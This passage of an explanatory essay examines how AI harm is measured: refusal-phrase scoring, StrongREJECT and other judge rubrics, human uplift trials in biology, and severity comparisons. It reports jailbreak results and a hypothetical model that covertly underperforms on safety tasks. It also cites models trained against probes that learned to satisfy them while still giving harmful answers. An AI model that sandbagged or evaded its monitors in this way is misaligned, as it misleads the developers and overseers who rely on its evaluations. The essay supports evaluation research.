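The 89% figure probably overstates how much usable content the replies contained. Replies beginning with "How" often turned the request back into a question, and WildGuard also labeled replies harmful when they only repeated the request or had just begun to comply. The pattern also varies by model. The "Okay" after a blank line made two Qwen3 base models refuse unsafe prompts less often but made Olmo refuse them more often.

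Training can also change how a model responds when it doesn't comply. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) started with two models that seldom refused: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral 7B. The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that detect harmful content from a model's internal activity. They trained the models to produce activity that the probes would not flag, and kept refitting the probes as the models changed.

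On 100 harmful prompts, harmful compliance became less common. Some replies became soft refusals, which steer towards something harmless without declining. Others were "pseudo-compliance", which looks like an answer but contains no usable instructions, and many were disrupted text. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the retrained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies from the selected versions, so a score based on refusal openings would probably have missed most of the improvement.

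The researchers then tried to remove refusals from the retrained models. This changed the harmfulness of their replies by between −0.03 and +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the same procedure raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. The retrained models rarely refused in the first place. Their safety depended on replying with broken text, which is not a satisfactory response either.

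Another way to go beyond counting refusals is to compare the severity of each reply with that of its prompt. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people rate the severity of sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence in 1,250 prompts and in the replies from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, with content filters turned off. The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%.

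The 36% sounds worse than it is. The paper's counts imply that about 364 of the 447 equal pairs were harmless prompts with harmless replies. The results are clearer when split by the type of prompt:

| | Harmful prompts (about 854) | Harmless prompts (about 396) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply less severe | 763 (89%) | Not possible |
| Reply equally severe | 83 (10%) | 364 (92%) |
| Reply more severe | 8 (1%) | 32 (8%) |

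Of the 141 replies with any harmful content, 32 followed harmless prompts. A test that used only harmful prompts would have missed them, though 29 of the 32 were at the lowest harmful level. Because annotators wrote the prompts to cover the whole range of severity, none of these rates describe ordinary use. The rates also depend on human labels, since only 23% of GPT-5's harm labels for the replies agreed with the human ones.

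A violent story and a workable attack plan might get the same severity label, even though only the plan is useful to an attacker, who would still have to carry it out. Hateful messages and encouragement to self-harm can hurt the reader directly. A low probability of practical use is therefore reassuring for outputs like attack plans, but irrelevant when reading the text is what causes the harm.

In Bugaud's results, similar compliance rates came with very different rates of harmful content. The five open-weight models complied with 25.0% of requests for help with election manipulation and 24.7% of those for help with environmental crime. At the stricter cutoff, which required a rating of at least 4 out of 5 for harmful guidance, the rates were 9.3% and 0.7%, or about 28 and 2 replies out of 300. The models complied with labour exploitation requests about twice as often as with election requests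 (49.7%), but only 5.7% of the labour replies met the stricter cutoff, compared with 9.3% of the election replies. A judge model assigned these ratings, and nobody tested whether the guidance would work.

The product built around a model also affects what users receive. Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that adds its own instructions and filters. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. For 22 prompts, Copilot returned an empty reply on three separate attempts, which Bugaud counted as a refusal. A token score calculated from the model's probabilities would not reflect the effect of a filter that deletes the reply afterwards.

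### Scoring usefulness as well as non-refusal

Many early jailbreak studies counted a reply as a success if it didn't explicitly refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one such result, a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The published example appeared to show the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full replies in the reproduction were generally vacuous or incoherent.

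Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, therefore scores usefulness as well as non-refusal. A judge model decides whether the reply refused, then rates how specific and how convincing it was from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

For example, a reply that says only "Sure, happy to help" should get 1 for both ratings and so score 0, the same as a refusal. If a reply gets 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, these become 1 and 0.5, and the score is 0.75. The formula combines the first three steps of the chain in one number, which is useful for comparing jailbreaks but hides why a score is low. An average of 0.1 could come from a model that almost always refuses or from one that always complies badly, and an improvement in capability would affect these models very differently.

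Souly and colleagues checked the rubric by having five people rate 1,361 replies to prompts altered by 17 kinds of jailbreak, and took the median rating for each reply. The table compares StrongREJECT with a search for refusal phrases, a prompted judge called PAIR, and the HarmBench classifier, which was trained to recognise harmful replies. All ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average overestimate | Average absolute error, all replies | Average absolute error, replies people rated above 0 | Spearman correlation across jailbreaks |
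|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| PAIR | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| HarmBench | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

The search for refusal phrases ranked the jailbreaks in roughly the opposite order to the human ratings. With only 17 jailbreaks, this reversal could be due to chance, but there is also a plausible explanation. Souly and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks that suppress refusals also tend to make the model less capable. In two further experiments, they found that rewriting prompts as jailbreaks significantly reduced models' ability to answer them. An intervention that raises compliance can therefore lower the quality of the content, so the steps of the chain are not independent.

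StrongREJECT is not much better than PAIR on replies that people rated above zero, with an average error of 0.196 against PAIR's 0.224. Most of its overall advantage therefore comes from recognising worthless replies, and it is less precise about how useful the others are.

A convincing reply can also be wrong. Under the rubric, the judge model rates how convincing the content is, which is only a proxy for whether it would work. The questions are also a limited test of the last step in the chain, because Souly and colleagues chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. That was sensible for a public benchmark, since it makes answers easy to check and safe to publish, but it makes a high score weak evidence that the model added anything.

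In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 20 rubrics, classifiers and other measures. They defined a harmful reply as one that is unsafe, relevant and useful. For each harmful prompt, they collected four harmful replies and eight others, which included refusals, answers to different questions, a repetition of the prompt and an empty promise to help. A measure received half credit if it scored every harmful reply above the safe ones, and full credit if it also scored them above the irrelevant and useless ones.

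StrongREJECT scored highest of the four prompted judges, at 0.750 out of 1, while the three methods based on refusal phrases scored 0.005 or less. But all the prompted judges had trouble with replies that promised help and gave none. One judge was instructed to treat a reply such as "Sure" without details as harmless, yet it gave such replies an average harmfulness of 0.961. In one case, it gave the maximum score to "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide to stealing your neighbors puppy", with no guide, and only 0.667 to a reply that described how people steal pets.

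An opening-token score would probably make the same mistake, because it counts openings like "Sure, here is" as compliance. Agreement between the score and such a judge would therefore not be evidence that the score tracks useful content.

Simple word overlap with a reference answer scored 0.823, higher than any of the prompted judges, probably because the test included empty and irrelevant replies, which share few words with a full answer. Word overlap requires a harmful reference answer for every prompt, and it can't distinguish a correct instruction from a similar one with a critical error.

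Some later rubrics rate practicality directly. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes the level of risk and the feasibility of carrying out the content among its ten measures. In its tests of 19 reasoning models, turning on visible thinking made mid-sized models safer but increased actionable risks in larger ones. A feasibility rating is closer to real-world harm than a refusal rate, but it is still a judgment about a text, and testing whether people can use the text requires human participants.

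### Whether access to a model helps people

Researchers use "uplift" to mean a change in what people can do because they have access to a model. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety research uses the word for increases in capability, with a focus on whether they create or amplify risk, while research on human performance uses it for measurable gains of any kind. For the last step in the chain, the relevant quantity is the difference between what people can do with a model and what similar people can do with all the same resources except the model. Comparing people who have a model with people who have no resources at all would exaggerate the model's contribution.

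Tests of models without human users had already raised concern. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on difficult questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22.1% for virologists in their own specialities. This is evidence about the quality of the model's answers, but it doesn't show that a novice would ask the right question, recognise a good answer or have the manual skill to follow it.

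Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could get good answers. They gave 57 people with little biology experience computer-based problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten without a technical background alternated between using language models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, did the coding problems with one or the other. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

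Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four question sets with a comparison, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests refusals were not much of an obstacle for people working patiently with several models.

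The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so multiplying a benchmark score by a compliance rate would overstate what these novices could do. The gap could shrink as people get better at using models, even if the models stay the same.

Laboratory work gave a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus. Their only human guidance was safety training and a session on using language models. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and the assessors didn't know which participants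 had used them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models greatly reducing the completion rate or more than doubling it. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

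The other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in that group completed the step. A statistical model that pooled the tasks, chosen after the trial, estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

For the three core tasks together, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. At the 6.6% baseline, that means about two extra successes per 100 people, with a range from two fewer to nine more. This absolute difference matters more than the ratio for estimating harm, because even a tenfold increase adds few successes if almost nobody succeeds to begin with.

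The two studies used models from about the same time, so the contrast between 4.16 and 1.42 is informative, even though the participants and outcomes differed. Models helped novices answer questions much more than they helped them do laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models also often gave incorrect details for one of the core tasks, which is an error in content, unlike handling errors such as an unsteady hand or a contaminated sample.

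Both results may be out of date, since much stronger models have appeared since the summer of 2025 and a new trial might find a larger effect. A null result for one set of models can't show that later models are safe.

These trials also don't measure intention. The organisers recruited everyone to attempt the tasks, so the results can't show how many people outside the study would try, or whether a model would encourage someone who would otherwise have given up. More participants in the group with models started the laboratory tasks, which hints at the second effect. Researchers can't ethically run a trial of real attacks, so they have to use other evidence, such as past cases, to estimate the probability that somebody uses the information, and the estimate will remain uncertain.

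### Accepting the work and doing it badly

A compliant opening can also hide a failure to help with something worthwhile. Suppose a model receives two sets of equally difficult coding tasks, one described in the instructions as research on making models safer and the other as research on making them more capable. The model accepts every task but completes 60% of the capabilities tasks and only 40% of the safety tasks, and doesn't tell its users that it could have done better.

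The tasks are matched, so a lack of ability can't easily explain the difference. This covert underperformance is harder to detect than an open refusal, which is easy to count.

The model in this example complies, since it accepts the tasks and attempts them. An opening-token score could correctly predict this without detecting the problem with the quality of the work. Someone reading the finished code might miss the problem too, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest failure. Detecting such behaviour requires grading the model's work on matched tasks that differ only in their description.

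The effect of covert underperformance on harm depends on the request. If a model secretly does poor work for a fraudster, fewer people lose money, but if it does so in a test of a safety measure, developers may abandon a method that works or rely on one that doesn't. In a capability test, a developer might conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when it merely did the task badly on that occasion.

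### Why measure propensity at all

Serious harms are hard to measure directly because they are rare, and by the time there are enough cases to estimate a rate, the damage has happened. It is also hard to trace a particular fraud or attack to a particular reply. Compliance is far removed from harm, but a developer can measure it before release and change the model in response. If the later factors stay the same, halving the compliance rate halves the expected harm, even if no one knows what those factors are.

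Propensity measures also remain useful when capability changes. Suppose the developer of model A in the invented example decided that it needed no safeguards because it led to only three frauds per million requests. A later version with the same 30% compliance rate but answers as good as model B's would lead to 360 frauds per million. The developer could have recognized this danger from the early version's compliance rate. The early version would have had a low score on a usefulness measure such as StrongREJECT because its answers were poor.

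Trials are also slow. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended, when the models it tested were no longer the latest. Developers can recalculate a token score for every new version and use expensive trials where compliance is high or the possible harm is severe.

This defence works only if the score tracks compliance in the new model as well as the old one. As a model becomes more capable, its propensities and the wording of its refusals can both change. A score can also stop working if developers train against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that models trained against fixed probes learned to satisfy them completely while continuing to give harmful answers. Those probes read internal activity instead of token probabilities, but a model trained to lower the probability of "Sure" could likewise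 learn to begin its harmful answers with another word.
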